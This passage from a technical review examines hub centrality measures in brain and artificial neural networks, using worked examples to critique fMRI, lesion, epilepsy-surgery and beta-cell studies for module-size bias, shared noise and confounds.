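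His edges came from interventions rather than correlations, and the networks had only eight hidden neurons, so the result applies to hub rankings only by analogy. It is still a good reason to run the same check on them, and the check takes little work. Unit 12 of one randomly initialised network has no counterpart in another, so a researcher can instead compare overall properties, such as how many edges the top ten units have, or compare a trained network with its own starting weights, where the units do correspond. If a unit is already a hub before training, its position comes from the architecture or the inputs, although the trained network may still have come to rely on it.

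### Replication in other populations

Resampling reuses the same people or documents, so it can't show whether a ranking holds in other samples. Ranjan and Odegaard (2025), in *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans*, compared rankings between separate groups. People rated how vividly they could imagine various scenes and sensations. Each item was a node, and the edges were regularised partial correlations between the ratings. One questionnaire had 32 items, with data from 541 people in Florida and 1,651 in Poland. The other had 21 items, with data from 334 people in Florida and 217 in London.

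| Groups with no shared participants | Strength | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Florida and first Polish subsample of 600 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Florida and second Polish subsample of 600 | – | 0.31 |
| Florida and all of Poland | – | 0.57 |
| Florida and London | – | 0.76 |
| The two Polish subsamples | 0.69 | – |

The values are correlations between the centralities of the same items in two groups, and a dash means the text gives no figure. Ranjan and Odegaard also report much higher correlations, up to 0.93 for strength, but the groups in those pairs share participants, such as a Polish subsample and the full Polish sample.

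Betweenness did not replicate. Its median correlation was 0.08, including comparisons with networks built from language models' answers. Ranjan and Odegaard suggest that betweenness reflects personal experience, which varies between individuals. A simpler explanation is that the betweenness rankings were unstable even within a single sample, since their CS-coefficient was below 0.25 in most of the networks. A ranking that changes when some people are dropped from the sample is unlikely to reappear in another country.

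The agreement on closeness is more surprising, because closeness had low CS-coefficients in the PTSD data and depends on shortest paths. One reason may be that closeness adds up a unit's distances to all the others, so a small error in one path changes the total only slightly. With betweenness, the same error can move a whole point from one unit to another. Closeness can be stable in such graphs even if its meaning there is open to objection.

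### Why a stable ranking can still be wrong

All these checks measure how much a ranking changes when the data change, so they can't detect an error that affects every sample in the same way. In the earlier example of a hidden signal behind units A, B and C, B had the highest betweenness although nothing passed through it. The estimated correlation between A and C would have to rise from 0.09 to more than 0.135 before the shortest path stopped running through B. With 10,000 independent samples, the standard error of that estimate is only about 0.01, so B would come first in practically every bootstrap draw. B would also come first in a replication in another population with the same hidden signal.

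More data can make this kind of error more stable under resampling. In Novelli and Lizier's longer recordings, weak indirect correlations became significant, and they would reappear in any resample of the same data.

The bootstrap also holds the researcher's choices fixed. Epskamp and Fried estimated a network of 20 symptoms from 221 people, using three settings of the parameter that controls how strongly the method favors sparse networks. The lowest setting produced 105 edges and the highest 87. Every bootstrap draw uses the same setting, so the width of a rank range does not reflect the differences between settings. Reporting the ranks separately for several thresholds, conversions and treatments of negative correlations would show at least this part of the uncertainty.

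A ranking can be compared with the true one only in a simulation, as in the ring of eight nodes. Researchers can do this for their own data by treating the estimated network as the truth, generating artificial datasets from it, and checking how well the method recovers the centralities. When Epskamp and Fried did this with their PTSD network, samples of 250 people gave strengths that correlated at more than 0.8 with the true values. But the artificial data came from a partial correlation network with no hidden causes, so this check measures sampling error assuming the model is right.

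## Hubs observed in brain recordings

Nobody knows the true hub ranking of a living brain, so researchers support their rankings indirectly, by showing that a ranking stays similar under small changes to the analysis or agrees with earlier findings.

### Twelve regions from eighteen people

In *Uncovering Intrinsic Modular Organization of Spontaneous Brain Activity in Humans*, He, Wang and colleagues (2009) used fMRI scans of 18 people at rest and divided each brain into 90 regions. They tested whether the correlation between each pair of regions was consistently present across the 18 people, and kept only the pairs that passed a strict correction for multiple testing. This cut-off, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.44, left 337 of the 4,005 possible edges, each with a weight of 1. Maximising modularity split the graph into five modules of 14 to 20 regions, which roughly match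 known systems such as vision and movement.

They called a region a global hub if its betweenness was more than one standard deviation above the mean. Twelve regions qualified, including these six:

| Region | Relative betweenness | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Right parahippocampal gyrus | 4.11 | 14 |
| Right middle frontal gyrus | 4.04 | 10 |
| Left precentral gyrus | 3.85 | 11 |
| Right superior occipital gyrus | 2.33 | 12 |
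| Left fusiform gyrus | 2.25 | 6 |
| Right middle cingulate gyrus | 2.08 | 6 |

The average region in this graph has 7.5 edges, so the last two are hubs with fewer edges than average.

A rule of "one standard deviation above the mean" finds hubs in almost any graph. If 90 scores follow a bell curve, about 14 of them will pass, so the interesting result is which regions passed. The paper also uses "hub" in more than one sense. A second scheme classifies regions by their betweenness within their own module and by their participation coefficient, and it labels nine of the twelve global hubs "connector non-hubs".

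He et al. repeated the analysis at four looser thresholds and report that the hubs were stable. However, their stability plot shows how often a region's betweenness was above the mean, a much weaker criterion than being a standard deviation above it. The five graphs also overlap heavily, because each looser one contains every edge of the stricter ones. Betweenness depends strongly on the links between modules, and the strictest graph has only 41 of those. The next threshold adds about 95 edges, so the full hub list at each threshold would have been more informative.

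The correlation matrices from two halves of the sample, with nine people in each, correlated at 0.90. Each gave five modules, although both fusiform gyri moved from one module to another. The hubs, one of which is the left fusiform gyrus, were not compared between the two groups.

### Several measures on the same scans

Lord, Expert and colleagues compared several measures on seven-minute resting scans of 16 people, again with 90 regions (*Insights into Brain Architectures from the Homological Scaffolds of Functional Connectivity Networks*, 2016). They built a measure from loops in the graph so that it would need no threshold.

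The procedure starts with no edges and adds them one at a time, from the strongest correlation to the weakest. Sometimes four or more edges form a loop with no shortcut across it. The loop's persistence is the number of steps before weaker edges fill it with triangles. Each edge's weight is the total persistence of the loops it belongs to. The weighted edges form a second graph, the scaffold, and a region's score is the sum of its edge weights in that graph. Regions score highly if they link other regions that correlate only weakly with each other.

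Fourteen regions had scaffold scores more than one standard deviation above the mean. Five of them were also hubs by degree and four by betweenness. If there were 14 hubs by each measure, two random lists would share about two regions, so the overlap is larger than expected by chance, but most of the hubs still differ between measures. Across all 90 regions, the scaffold score correlated more strongly with betweenness (about 0.4) than with degree, even though it shared one more hub with degree.

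How closely the standard measures agreed depended on the threshold. Lord and colleagues computed degree and betweenness at eleven densities from 10% to 60%. The two were significantly correlated at 10% and from 35% to 55%, but not from 15% to 30% or at 60%. Joyce and colleagues had found closer agreement in their ten volunteers. Because the agreement varies, a researcher can't assume that either measure can replace the other.

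In the thresholded graphs, regions with high scaffold scores had neighbours that were poorly connected to one another, but this relationship reversed in the full weighted graph. For weighted betweenness, Lord and colleagues describe an algorithm that follows the links with the smallest weight, and they don't mention converting correlations into lengths. If they didn't convert them, the algorithm treated strong correlations as long distances.

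The scaffold also depends on arbitrary choices. More than one set of edges can represent the same loop, and the software picks one set and keeps it for as long as the loop persists. Lord and colleagues acknowledge that the scaffolds are "not well-defined" for this reason.

### Why degree follows module size

Some of the best-known hub maps are based on degree. In *Cortical hubs revealed by intrinsic functional connectivity*, Buckner, Sepulcre and colleagues (2009) counted how many other voxels (the small cubes that make up a brain scan) each voxel correlated with strongly. In two datasets of 24 people each, many of the hubs were in the default-mode system, a set of regions that is more active at rest than during most tasks. The hubs also coincided with the places where amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, builds up.

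Buckner and colleagues describe hubs as areas that connect distinct, specialised systems. A count of edges can't show this, because it doesn't record where the edges go. Power and colleagues made this objection central in 2013. They found that the size of a region's module explained much of its degree, because a unit in a correlation graph tends to correlate with most of the other members of its module. They argued that earlier studies may have mistaken parts of large systems for critical nodes.

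A simple example shows how strong the effect can be. Take one module of 50 units and another of 10. Within each module every pair correlates at 0.4, and between modules the correlations are zero. The strengths are

$$s_{\text{large}}=49\times0.4=19.6,\qquad s_{\text{small}}=9\times0.4=3.6$$

All 50 units in the large module rank above all 10 in the small one, although every unit is equally correlated with the others in its own module. In terms of the earlier identity, units in the large module correlate at 0.63 with the summed activity of all units, and those in the small module at 0.14, because the large module contributes most of the sum.

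Now give one unit in the small module a correlation of 0.15 with every unit in the large module. It is the only unit that shares activity with both:

| Unit | Strength | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Any unit in the large module | 19.75 | 0.02 |
| The connecting unit | 11.1 | 0.44 |
| Any other unit in the small module | 3.6 | 0 |

By strength, the connecting unit ranks 51st of 60. By participation it ranks first.

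In a correlation graph, one signal shared by 50 units creates 1,225 edges, one for each pair, so units in large modules tend to have high degree. In voxel maps, a module's size is the volume of brain it occupies, so a system that covers a large area will have high-degree voxels throughout. This problem arises less readily in a graph of physical wiring, where every edge needs its own fibres.

The match between degree and amyloid doesn't show whether high-degree voxels connect different systems. If amyloid builds up in the default-mode system for any reason, and that system is large, its voxels will have both high degree and high amyloid. The match may well be medically important even if those voxels don't connect different systems.

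The objection is weaker for the twelve hub regions that He and colleagues found, because the modules in their network are similar in size and each contains two or three of the hubs. Two key default-mode regions, the posterior cingulate cortex and the precuneus, are not among the twelve.

Power and colleagues proposed two replacements for degree: a region's participation across modules, and the number of systems represented within a small volume around it. Both methods identified a similar scattered set of regions, in which the default-mode system is less prominent than in earlier lists. This agreement is encouraging, but both methods rely on a prior division of the brain into systems, so a mistake in that division could affect both.

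### Participation has a size problem of its own

The normalised participation coefficient described earlier corrects for module size, because the original version tends to be higher in small modules, the opposite of degree. To illustrate this, we can remove the connecting unit from the earlier example with modules of 50 and 10 units, and add a weak correlation of 0.05 between every pair of units in different modules. A unit in the large module then has a strength of 19.6 inside its module and 0.5 outside, so its participation is 0.05. A unit in the small module has 3.6 inside and 2.5 outside, so its participation is 0.48. He and colleagues count a region as a connector if its participation is above 0.3, so all ten units in the small module would be connectors, even though none of them has a special role.

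A threshold of 0.1 would remove the weak correlations and return every unit's participation to zero. Participation is more prone to this bias on a full weighted graph than on a thresholded one.

Pedersen and colleagues checked that unequal module sizes caused the problem by simulating graphs with four equal modules, where the original and normalised scores agreed closely. In their brain data, the correction changed scores most in parts of the cerebellum, including crus I, which rose from 0.46 to 0.72. In the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, the neurons with the highest normalised scores, which control the worm's movement, already had high original scores, and the correction changed the scores of other neurons most. Whether the correction changes the list of hubs therefore has to be checked for each network.

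*Organizing principles of whole-brain functional connectivity in zebrafish larvae* also uses participation rather than strength as its main criterion for hubs, because of Power and colleagues' objection to strength. Its recordings capture individual cells across the whole brain, using a calcium-sensitive dye or protein that makes active cells glow. The analysis pooled the cells of 11 larvae into 256 parcels, averaged the activity in each, and kept the full matrix of signed correlations.

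Instead of relying on one division into modules, it used a hierarchy of 24, with between 2 and 25 modules, and averaged each parcel's participation over all of them. The highest scores were concentrated in the hindbrain. Participation and strength correlated at only 0.16, and the top quarter of parcels on one measure had little overlap with the top quarter on the other. (The text compares participation with absolute strength, while the figure caption says signed strength, and these can give different rankings.)

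Averaging over 24 divisions makes the ranking less dependent on any one of them, but may not remove the size bias. One module in the forebrain splits off early in the hierarchy and never divides further, so its parcels stay in a module of about the same size while other modules get smaller.

The high-participation parcels were also among those most likely to change modules when the larvae saw a stimulus, such as a looming object or sudden darkness. Part of this effect may come from how participation is defined rather than from hubs behaving flexibly. A parcel with correlations spread over several modules is only loosely attached to its own, so a small change in the correlations is enough for the algorithm to reassign it.

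### How the choice of nodes changes the ranking

Module size depends partly on how the researcher divides the brain. In the example above, suppose a finer atlas cuts each of the ten units in the small module into five parcels. Parcels from the same original unit correlate at 0.8, and the other correlations within the module stay at 0.4. Each parcel then has a strength of 4 × 0.8 + 45 × 0.4 = 21.2, which puts the formerly small module ahead of the large one even though the brain itself hasn't changed.

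Power, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *Functional network organization of the human brain*, tried to reduce this arbitrariness by using 264 areas that they had reason to think were functionally distinct. They also built a voxel graph without short-distance links, because blurring from scanning and processing can by itself make neighbouring voxels correlate. In these graphs, they found that the default-mode system shares network properties with the sensory and motor systems, which doesn't suggest that it is especially central.

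Pooling cells creates a different problem, because parcels with many cells gain strength just from the averaging. In the zebrafish data, a few parcels contain very many cells and many contain few. Suppose every cell carries its parcel's signal plus independent noise with nine times the signal's variance, and the underlying signals of any two parcels correlate at 0.5. Averaging over more cells removes more of the noise, so the measured correlation is 0.25 between two parcels of 9 cells each and 0.495 between two parcels of 900 cells each. Participation is less affected, because noise in a parcel shrinks all its correlations by the same factor and leaves their proportions unchanged, though applying a threshold can change those proportions.

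Most of these studies combine participants' data before ranking regions, which assumes that a given location has the same function in everyone. Suppose a region belongs to system A in half of the participants and to system B in the other half. In each person, it correlates at 0.4 with its own system and at 0 with the other, so its participation coefficient is 0. In the group average, it correlates at 0.2 with both. If the systems are equal in size, its participation coefficient is then 0.5, the maximum for two modules, although the region does not connect the two systems in any participant.

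Gordon, Lynch and colleagues (2018) raise concerns about group averages in *Three Distinct Sets of Connector Hubs Integrate Human Brain Function*, and divide connector hubs into three sets according to the systems they join. One set links control systems with sensory and motor systems, another links control systems with the default-mode system, and the third links control systems with one another. The sets behave differently during tasks, which a single hub score would hide. In *Functional System and Areal Organization of a Highly Sampled Individual Human Brain*, Laumann, Gordon and colleagues (2015) scanned one person intensively and found network features absent from the group-level organisation. Recovering such features requires more data from each person rather than an average over more people.

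Power and colleagues' second method may be particularly sensitive to these differences. If the border between two systems shifts by a few millimetres between people, the area around it can easily look like a meeting point on a group map.

### Noise that many regions share

Head movement disturbs the fMRI signal in many regions at once. *Defining and Describing the Functional Network Organization of the Healthy Human Brain* (Power, 2014) describes such an artefact in resting scans. The thesis also covers ways to keep movement from distorting comparisons between groups, which matters if patients or children move more than healthy adults.

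Shared noise can make regions look like hubs even when their true activity is unrelated. Suppose the true activity of 90 regions is independent, with a variance of 1. A movement signal, also with a variance of 1, enters ten of the regions at full amplitude and the other 80 at 0.3 of that amplitude. The correlation is then 0.5 between two of the ten, 0.20 between one of the ten and one of the 80, and 0.08 between two of the 80. Each of the ten has a node strength (summed correlation) of 20.8, compared with 8.6 for each of the 80. At a threshold of 0.44, as in the twelve-hub study, each of the ten is connected to the other nine, and the 80 have no edges. The apparent module of well-connected regions only reflects where movement affects the scan most.

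Some recordings have high correlations nearly everywhere. In *Revealing Topological Organization of Human Brain Functional Networks*, Niu, Wang and colleagues (2012) measured blood oxygen by shining near-infrared light through the skull at 46 locations. They excluded 6 of their 21 participants because of movement artefacts or badly placed probes. In the remaining 15, the average correlation between locations was 0.54, so a single component accounts for at least 55% of the variance in the averaged matrix. Some of this shared variance may come from brain activity, but blood flow in the scalp, which the light also crosses, is another plausible source.

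These data also show why a cut-off from one study can't be reused in another. Niu and colleagues' correlations are roughly normally distributed, with the top 10% above 0.67, so about 84% of them should exceed 0.44. In the fMRI study, a cut-off of 0.44 kept 8% of the edges.

Niu and colleagues tested reproducibility by comparing a group of seven people with a group of eight, and the first four minutes of each recording with the last four. They found that the network properties, including the hubs, were highly reproducible. But scalp blood flow would be present in both groups and in both halves of a recording, so these comparisons can't rule it out as an explanation.

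Even independent errors can produce clusters of false hubs when neighbouring units have similar signals. Haas, Goswami and Luxburg (2023) studied this in climate data, where researchers build correlation graphs from measurements at points on the globe. They simulated fields with the same statistical structure everywhere, so no point was more central than another, and still found clusters of high-degree nodes. If chance makes the estimated correlation between two distant points too high, it will also be too high for their neighbours, which carry nearly the same signal. A single error therefore produces many false edges. Signals in a brain scan also vary smoothly between neighbouring voxels, so a plausible-looking patch of high-degree voxels is weaker evidence of real hubs than it seems. Haas and colleagues add that common resampling procedures are not suited to detecting the problem.

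Movement, at least, can be checked more directly, because fMRI software estimates the position of the head at every time point. Researchers can measure how closely each region's signal follows these estimates and see whether the regions that follow them most closely also rank highest as hubs. They can also compare the hub lists of the participants who moved most with those of the participants who moved least.

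## Lesion and silencing studies in living tissue

Strokes, tumours and surgery disable parts of the brain, which lets researchers test whether people depend more on hub regions than on others. Researchers typically rank the regions of healthy brains by centrality, look up the ranks of the regions each patient has lost, and check whether patients who lost higher-ranked regions are worse off. "Worse off" can mean a change in the patient's own correlation graph or in what the patient can do, but only a change in what the patient can do shows that a person depends on the region.

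### Connector damage and modularity

Gratton, Nomura and colleagues (2012), in *Focal Brain Lesions to Critical Locations Cause Widespread Disruption*, scanned 35 patients at rest, of whom 25 had had a stroke, six had a head injury and four had a tumour. They used scans of 24 healthy people to build a reference graph of 90 regions in four modules, and computed each region's participation coefficient and within-module degree. They then gave each patient two damage scores by averaging each measure over the damaged regions, weighted by how much of each region the lesion had destroyed.

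Patients with more damage to high-participation regions had graphs with lower modularity. The correlation was −0.41, so this damage accounts for about 17% of the variation in modularity between patients. Damage to regions with high within-module degree showed no such relationship (correlation 0.14), and the two correlations differed significantly. In the 31 patients whose lesions were on one side, more damage to high-participation regions also went with lower modularity in the undamaged hemisphere. Lesion size did not predict modularity.

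These figures come from graphs with a density of 15% or 20%, and each is the strongest result from five densities. The whole-brain correlation ranges from −0.28 to −0.41, but with 35 patients a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.33 to be significant at the 5% level. The correlation for the undamaged hemisphere ranges from −0.09 to −0.44.

The comparison between the two measures is also uneven, because the participation damage score partly measures how severe the local damage is and the within-module degree score mostly doesn't. Participation is never negative, so its damage score rises with the share of a region that the lesion destroys. A region with a participation of 0.5 contributes 0.1 if a fifth of it is destroyed and 0.4 if four fifths are. Within-module degree is a z-score that averages zero, so heavier damage raises the score for some regions and lowers it for others. The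 check on lesion size only partly addresses this problem, because a large lesion may destroy only a small part of many regions.

Damage to connectors lowers modularity in real brains, but deleting a connector from a graph normally raises it, because the deletion removes links between modules. In the seven-unit graph from earlier, deleting unit 4 leaves two separate triangles and raises modularity from 0.37 to 0.5, while deleting unit 1, which has edges only inside its own triangle, lowers it to 0.32. *Investigating the network consequences of focal brain lesions* discusses this mismatch. One proposed explanation is that a lesion first removes a region and its links, and the surviving regions then slowly change how they work together. Gratton and colleagues also concluded that losing connectors reorganises the graph instead of merely removing some edges. If so, deleting a node from a graph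 can't predict even whether real damage will raise or lower modularity.

Patients also had lower modularity than the healthy group, including in the undamaged hemisphere. But the healthy volunteers were 24 years old on average, while the patients were 60, and each volunteer contributed about 43 minutes of scanning, compared with 10 for each patient. Age or scan length could explain the difference in modularity. The comparison among patients at least avoids the difference in scan length.

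### Two kinds of hub and nine cognitive domains

In 2014, Warren, Power and colleagues studied the behavioural effects of brain damage in 30 patients from a database in Iowa. Nineteen had damage at one of six "target" locations, which rank high on the two measures Power and colleagues had proposed as replacements for degree. The other eleven had damage at one of two "control" locations, which rank high by degree. The researchers predicted that target damage would cause broad impairment and control damage would cause narrower impairment.

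According to the University of Iowa's *Research may help inform prognosis and rehabilitation efforts*, the target group was significantly impaired in all nine cognitive domains, including memory, language, perception and motor performance. The control group was impaired only in executive, emotional and adaptive functions. The target group had significantly greater deficits than the control group in seven of the nine domains.

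The count of nine against three probably exaggerates the difference, because the groups differ in size. If both groups really scored 0.65 standard deviations below normal in some domain, a standard test would detect this about 75% of the time with 19 patients but only about 47% with 11. The direct comparison between the groups doesn't have this flaw, so it is the better evidence.

Another strength of the study is that it located the hubs in healthy brains. WashU's *Damage to brain ‘hubs’ causes extensive impairment* (2014) quotes one of the researchers as saying that these hubs would have been hard to find from patients alone, because injuries that affect only a hub are relatively rare. This rarity also weakens the study, because most lesions that hit a hub will damage other tissue too. In addition, two control locations give only weak support for a conclusion about high-degree regions in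 general.

The six target locations may simply have important functions that any neurologist knows about. Warren, Denburg and colleagues addressed this possibility in *Brain network theory can predict whether neuropsychological outcomes will differ* by having clinical neuropsychologists predict the cognitive profiles of patients with focal lesions. Patients with damage in high-participation regions had broader impairments than the clinicians expected from the location of the lesion. Participation therefore seems to add something to conventional clinical knowledge, although it may be a proxy for some other property of those locations.

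### Hubs in grey matter or cables in white matter

*Cognitive impairment after focal brain lesions* (Reber et al., 2021) compared two measures of lesion location in groups of 402 and 102 patients. The study used participation coefficient to identify functional hubs in grey matter, and edge density, the number of the brain's connections that run through a given spot, to identify structural hubs in white matter. Damage to the structural hubs predicted general cognitive impairment better than damage to the functional hubs did.

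This result and the Iowa result could both be true, because participation could predict impairment better than degree but worse than edge density. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a single measure of general impairment can miss a pattern spread over nine domains. But the larger study undermines the usual interpretation of the smaller one, because a lesion in the cortex often extends into the fibres beneath it.

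Suppose that impairment depends only on fibre damage, that the two correlate at 0.6, and that fibre damage correlates at 0.5 with damage to high-participation regions. Damage to those regions will then correlate with impairment at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, even though it contributes nothing to the impairment. A researcher who measures only damage to those regions would wrongly attribute the impairment to hub damage.

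Language after stroke gives a further reason not to treat participation as the one measure that matters. *Chronic post-stroke aphasia severity is determined by fragmentation*, to shorten its title, examines the white matter networks that survive a stroke and relates the position of each language region to a patient's score on a standard aphasia test, where higher is better. The second figure in each cell is the correlation that remains after controlling for damage to the region's module, and a dash means that it was no longer significant:

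| Region | Participation | Within-module degree |
|---|---|---|
| Pars triangularis (frontal lobe) | 0.48, then 0.27 | 0.27, then – |
| Pars opercularis (frontal lobe) | 0.43, then 0.29 | 0.35, then – |
| Superior temporal gyrus | 0.39, then 0.21 | 0.51, then 0.29 |

Participation is more informative than links within the module in the two frontal regions, but those links matter at least as much in the temporal region. The correction considerably reduces the explained variance in all three regions. For the pars triangularis, the variance explained by participation falls from 24% to 7%. These graphs show fibres in damaged brains, so they test a different claim from a ranking based on correlations in healthy people.

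### Resected regions and their neighbours in epilepsy

Epilepsy surgeons remove brain tissue to stop seizures. One theory holds that an abnormal hub helps to start or spread seizures, so removing it should help the patient. In *Neighbourhood topology unveils pathological hubs in the brain networks of epilepsy-surgery patients*, Di Gaetano, Santos and colleagues (2026) analysed preoperative recordings from 91 patients, 62 of whom became seizure-free after surgery. The recordings were made with magnetoencephalography, which uses sensors outside the head to detect the magnetic fields produced by neural activity. Each graph covered 90 brain regions, with edges between regions whose rhythms kept a consistent phase difference, and retained about 5% of the possible edges.

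For every patient, they tested eight measures in seven frequency bands. The table gives the share of patients with a significant difference, averaged over all 56 tests:

| Comparison | First group more central | First group less central |
|---|---|---|
| Resected regions and all others | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| Resected regions and those not connected to them | 13.8% | 2.1% |
| Neighbours of resected regions and those not connected to resected regions | 37.9% | 0.6% |
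| Resected regions and their neighbours | 1.7% | 5.8% |

The first row directly tests whether surgeons remove hubs, and it shows little evidence that they do. The larger figures in the next two rows depend on how the groups were formed. A region counts as a neighbour if it has an edge to the resected area, and regions with many edges are more likely to have one there. If a surgeon removed ten of 90 regions at random, a remaining region with nine edges would have a 68% chance of being a neighbour, and one with two edges only 21%. The neighbours would therefore be more central than the unconnected regions even if the choice of resection were unrelated to hubs. The same selection raises the figure for resected regions in the second row, because it removes the best-connected regions from the comparison group. Repeating the analysis with randomly placed resections of the same size would show how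 much of the 13.8% and 37.9% comes from this selection.

Di Gaetano and colleagues instead interpret the pattern as support for the idea that abnormal hubs may lie next to the resected area rather than in it. In their view, removing the starting point of the seizures, the hub, or the connection between them may be enough to stop the seizures. This would explain why some patients recover even though no hub was removed, but it also makes the theory harder to refute.

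The link with outcome is weak. On the contrast between resected and unconnected regions, a randomly chosen seizure-free patient scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who still has seizures with probability 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. The probability is 0.64 for the contrast between neighbours and unconnected regions, 0.46 for the contrast between resected regions and neighbours, and 0.68 for all three combined. No difference between the two outcome groups was significant after correction for multiple testing.

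Earlier studies reported stronger results but had fewer patients. Di Gaetano and colleagues describe one in which the hubs lay inside the resected area in eight of 14 seizure-free patients and in none of the eight who were not seizure-free. Members of the same team then failed to confirm the link with outcome in 94 patients, and their classifier was only 49% accurate. Another group's method had scored 0.76 on the scale above with 31 patients, but it scored 0.65 in the new data. Differences in recording and analysis may partly explain these declines, but effects that shrink as samples grow are a common sign that small studies overestimated them.

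Removing hubs might also cause harm. *Dynamic hub load predicts cognitive decline after resective neurosurgery* derives two scores from participation in 40 short stretches of recording. One is the average over all regions and stretches. The other, the dynamic score, counts how often regions cross a participation threshold from one stretch to the next, so a region that stays far above the threshold adds nothing to it. The dynamic score therefore reflects instability more than high rank. It also describes the brain as a whole, so its success in predicting cognitive decline doesn't show that the removed tissue contained hubs.

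### Chosen sites, cut fibres and recovery

Lesions are not randomly assigned. Strokes follow the territories of arteries, so neighbouring regions tend to be damaged together, and surgeons choose where to cut partly by what they expect a patient to tolerate. Tanglay, Dadario and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Theory Measures and Their Application to Neurosurgical Eloquence*, point out that the patients who do worst after surgery often drop out of follow-up. If damage to hubs is especially harmful, this dropout would make the harm look milder than it is.

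Hub locations reportedly vary between people, and up to 8% have unexpected hubs in areas that were thought to matter little. A study that looks up each patient's lesion on a hub map from healthy volunteers will therefore misjudge whether some lesions hit a hub. These errors usually make a real effect look smaller, so a null result from such a study is not strong evidence that hubs are unimportant.

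The problem of severed fibres extends well beyond the study by Reber and colleagues. *Disconnection of network hubs and cognitive impairment after traumatic brain injury* (2015) concerns injuries that tear the axons between regions and so disrupt large networks. Such an injury can leave a region intact but cut its connections to other regions, in which case the harm can't be attributed to the region alone or to the wiring alone.

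Brains also change after an injury. In *Re-emergence of modular brain networks in stroke recovery*, modularity was significantly lower in 107 patients in the weeks after a stroke, but it had partly recovered in the 85 scanned at three months. A study that combines patients at different stages of recovery therefore combines the effects of damage and recovery. Hillary's *The Rich Get Richer* reports that connectivity increased during the first year after traumatic brain injury, disproportionately in the brain's core regions, so a region may rank high in an injured brain because of the injury.

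A lesion can change hubs elsewhere in the brain. *Macro-connectomics and microstructure predict dynamic plasticity patterns in the non-human primate brain* tracked the cortex of monkeys after damage to the hippocampus. Soon afterwards, participation dropped in most regions, especially those that had been hubs or had correlated strongly with the hippocampus before the lesion. These two factors explained 53% of the variation between regions. Some of this could be regression to the mean if the hub scores and the starting values of participation came from the same scans, because measurement error tends to inflate the highest scores.

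Magnetic stimulation through the skull avoids several of these difficulties. It disrupts a region too briefly for slow reorganisation to occur, and researchers can choose the site and compare it with a control site in the same person. *Network targets for therapeutic brain stimulation*, a review on treating pain, cites work in which stimulating each person's own hubs markedly impaired cognition. The stimulation still spreads to connected regions, so it tests the hub together with whatever the hub drives.

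### Silencing single cells

Researchers can record the activity of single cells, rank them as hubs and then interfere with a chosen one in the same piece of tissue. In *GABAergic hub neurons orchestrate synchrony in developing hippocampal networks* (2009), Bonifazi and colleagues imaged the developing hippocampus of rats and mice, where many cells become active together in waves. They set the direction of each edge by which cell became active first. A few cells had far more links than the rest, and perturbing just one of them could change the activity of the whole network. These hubs were inhibitory neurons with unusually far-reaching axons, which may explain their influence.

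Studies of the insulin-producing beta cells of the pancreas have led to a longer dispute. These cells sit in clusters called islets, where channels called gap junctions connect neighbouring cells electrically. When glucose is high, the cells' calcium levels rise and fall in rhythm. In *Beta Cell Hubs Dictate Pancreatic Islet Responses to Glucose* (2016), Johnston and colleagues identified highly correlated cells as hubs and silenced them with light. The islet's coordinated response collapsed, which appeared to confirm that the hubs controlled it.

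Satin, Zhang and Rorsman questioned this interpretation in 2020. They argued that electrical coupling can explain how excitation spreads through an islet, but does not obviously explain how silencing one cell could shut down the many active cells around it. They suggested that a chemical signal diffusing through the islet might be involved. Their objection concerns the mechanism and leaves open whether the silenced cells were special for the reason the graph implies.

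In 2023, Briggs and colleagues used experiments and simulations to compare cells that had many links in the correlation graph with other cells. The highly linked cells differed more in their internal dynamics, such as their metabolic activity, than in how strongly gap junctions coupled them to their neighbours.

Choosing hubs by correlation can even pick the wrong cell. Suppose all the cells in an islet follow the same sine wave, with delays spread evenly over a third of a cycle, or 120 degrees. The correlation between two cells is the cosine of their phase difference, so a threshold of 0.71 links cells that are up to 45 degrees apart. A cell in the middle of the wave is linked to 75% of the others. The first and last cells are each linked to only 37.5%, the lowest degree in the islet, even if the first cell sets the rhythm for the rest.

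Silencing the central cell would directly test whether the islet needs it. A convincing experiment would also silence cells with few links, cells that activate early, and cells matched for metabolic activity, and would check that the light affects only the targeted cell.

### Removing hubs from a simulated circuit

In a simulation, the wiring is known and controls can be exact. Jagdev, Bertram and Yu (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks*, simulated 1,000 neurons, a few of which had very many connections. They removed the 7.5% of excitatory neurons with the most synapses. For comparison, they removed the same number of excitatory neurons at random from one copy of the network, and the same number of synapses at random from another. They then measured the network's peak firing rate after a brief stimulus and, separately, how regular its rhythm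 was when only noise drove it:

| Network | Peak response to stimulus | Peak regularity score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | about 50 Hz | 20 |
| Random neurons removed | slightly lower | 17 |
| Random synapses removed | about 38 Hz | 13 |
| Hubs removed | about 10 Hz | 11 |

Removing the hubs did the most harm on both measures. Regularity fell by nine points, but the second control, random loss of the same number of synapses, accounts for seven of them, so most of that effect comes from losing synapses, wherever they are. The same control accounts for only about 12 of the 40 Hz drop in the response to a stimulus. Lesion studies in patients have no equivalent control, so they can't rule out that losing a hub region does more damage simply because more connections are lost with it.

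Jagdev and colleagues ranked neurons by their actual synapses. Joyce and colleagues used human correlation graphs instead, and judged the networks to be resilient when they deleted top-ranked nodes. One likely reason is that correlation creates extra triangles, so when a node is deleted, its neighbours usually still have edges to one another, whether or not the brain regions they represent could function without the deleted one.

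## Hubs observed in artificial networks

Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network exactly, on as many inputs as they like, so head movement, blood flow and differences between people are no longer a problem. The ranking still depends on the choice of inputs, edges and units, and it is hard to tell whether a unit ranks high because of something the network learned or something all the inputs share.

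### What PageRank picked out

Horta and colleagues built co-activation graphs for three image classifiers. Two small networks recognised handwritten digits and clothing, and a larger one sorted photos into six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. They ranked the units by PageRank and by strength (the sum of a unit's edge weights), which they call degree.

In a drawing of the clothing graph, units with high PageRank seemed to be in dense regions, and units with low PageRank in sparser areas or at the edges. Horta and colleagues judged this by eye and treat the role of the central units as an open question. If this impression is right, the units with high PageRank were mostly members of large groups of correlated units, as high-degree nodes tend to be in brain graphs.

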